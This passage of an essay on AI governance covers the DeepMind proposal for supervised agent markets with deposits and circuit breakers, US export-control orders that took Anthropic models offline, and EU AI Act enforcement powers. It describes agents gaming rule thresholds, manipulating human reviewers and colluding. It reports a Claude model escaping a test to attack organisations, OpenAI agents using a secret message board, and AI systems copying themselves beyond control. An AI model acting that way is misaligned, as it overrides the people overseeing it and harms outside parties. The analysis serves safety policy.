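But an authority doesn't need to be stronger than those it rules on if others who are strong enough will act on its rulings. The US Supreme Court has no army, yet in 1974 President Richard Nixon obeyed its order to hand over secret recordings, even though he headed the branch of government that enforces court orders. Congress was already moving to impeach him, and defying the Court would probably have made his removal certain.

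Human institutions could play the same part among AI systems by announcing which ones have broken the rules, so that the others know whom to act against. This would help a coalition that couldn't agree on when to act, but it wouldn't make an unwilling coalition act. In 1832 the same Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land, but the ruling didn't prevent the Cherokees' forced removal. A weak human referee could succeed only if most of the AI systems wanted its rulings followed, which again depends on whether they have a motive to resist each other, whether they collude, and how well aligned they are.

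Rivalry would still be worth having if it could only supplement human control, because it would make a human authority's job easier. Accepting this limit does mean giving up the hope that people could be safe among AI systems they can't control. But rival systems could explain evidence that the authority's staff don't understand. They would also make it easier to switch off a dangerous system, because people could use another one in the meantime. A country that ran its hospitals and power grid on a single AI might not dare to switch it off.

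### Building the authority into a market

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, sets out in some detail what the rules for competing AI systems might look like. It suggests that human-level AI might first appear as a large network of more limited agents that buy and sell each other's services. The network might be very dangerous even though no single agent would be. The paper proposes making these agents trade inside a controlled market.

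Every agent would have an identity it can't forge, tied to a legal owner. Before taking on risky work, an agent would have to deposit assets, which it would forfeit if an independent AI overseer found it had behaved maliciously or negligently. *Circuit breakers*, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop trading if something alarming happened, such as one group of agents rapidly acquiring computing power. Authorised people could shut down any agent, and no agent or group could accumulate more than a certain amount of power.

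The deposit is a clever answer to the problem at the end of the lawsuit, because an authority that couldn't force a strong agent to pay a fine can still keep money it already holds. But the deposit may have to be large. If an agent can gain 100 by cheating and the overseer catches a quarter of cheats, the deposit must exceed 400. No deposit would be large enough to deter an agent that expected to take over the whole market, because it would also expect to control the account holding the deposit.

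Agents would also try to get around the rules. If trading stops at 1,000 transactions a minute, an agent could make 999 to keep trading. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep some limits secret and change them often, much as auditors don't announce which accounts they will check. They also want people to approve important actions, but accept that a capable system could manipulate the reviewers or overwhelm them with requests.

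The market can't be completely sealed off, because agents that never affected the outside world would be useless. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper led by Tomašev, warns that a crisis among the agents could spread to the real economy and that outside regulation would still be necessary.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their design needs each agent to be aligned individually and someone to run the central machinery that identifies agents, holds deposits and stops trading. If powerful people or the AI network captured that machinery, they could switch off the safeguards or use them as a weapon. AgentCity's four clerks create a similar weak point on a smaller scale. The Tomašev design therefore shows how an authority could supervise a great many AI systems with few resources, but it still needs an authority that the systems can't overpower.

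### What governments can do in late 2026

Governments currently have that kind of authority over the leading AI companies in their own countries. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to the models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

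The order, a letter, was enough to make Anthropic withdraw a model that, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), hundreds of millions of people could use. The withdrawal was less disruptive because customers could switch to rivals' models or to Anthropic's older ones. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Commerce Department then relaxed the controls and that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable by 1 July.

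The order was less impressive as an example of fair refereeing. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company says it received only verbal evidence, and that the technique revealed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export law as the most likely basis for the order. The Commerce Department has often used that law to send private letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never one as broad as this. No other agency reviewed the decision, according to S&P Global (2026), and a senior official told Congress that none had to.

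Some observers wondered whether the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had declared the company a supply chain risk in February. Whether or not it was, an authority that can switch off one competitor without giving public reasons can also decide who wins. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

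The US government has continued to act informally. By late June, OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). In early August, officials reportedly finished a framework for advanced models without publishing it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Competitors can't easily report each other for breaking rules they haven't seen.

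The European Union's powers, by contrast, are slow but written down. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models and make them reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Its evaluators can ask for source code, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion. The fine for refusing to provide information or access can be up to 1% of turnover.

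In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to talk with developers first and keep its formal powers in reserve. It may have little choice, because the team that oversees the most advanced models is small. Christoph cites a recommendation that the team grow to at least 160 people by 2030.

The first serious test, now under way, concerns the attack on Hugging Face and a separate incident in which, according to Anthropic, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, it is still assessing their answers and could open formal investigations in December or January. The law exempts research, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers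 incidents during tests. OpenAI's agents had used their secret message board for about five days, so an investigation that begins five months later may lead to better safeguards but can't stop an attack.

The American and European powers also depend on companies keeping control of their AI systems. Both put pressure on companies, which have assets to lose and employees who can be imprisoned. A company can pass that pressure on to an AI system only while it controls the system. An AI that had escaped and copied itself to other people's computers would have no assets for a court to seize.

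People can create the same difficulty on purpose. A developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Governments can still act at a few chokepoints, perhaps by controlling the chips and data centres that large models need. But they can't use a letter like the one Anthropic received to recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. No authority stands above the American and Chinese governments, so any rules covering both countries' AI systems would have to rest on agreement between them or on the threat of sabotage.
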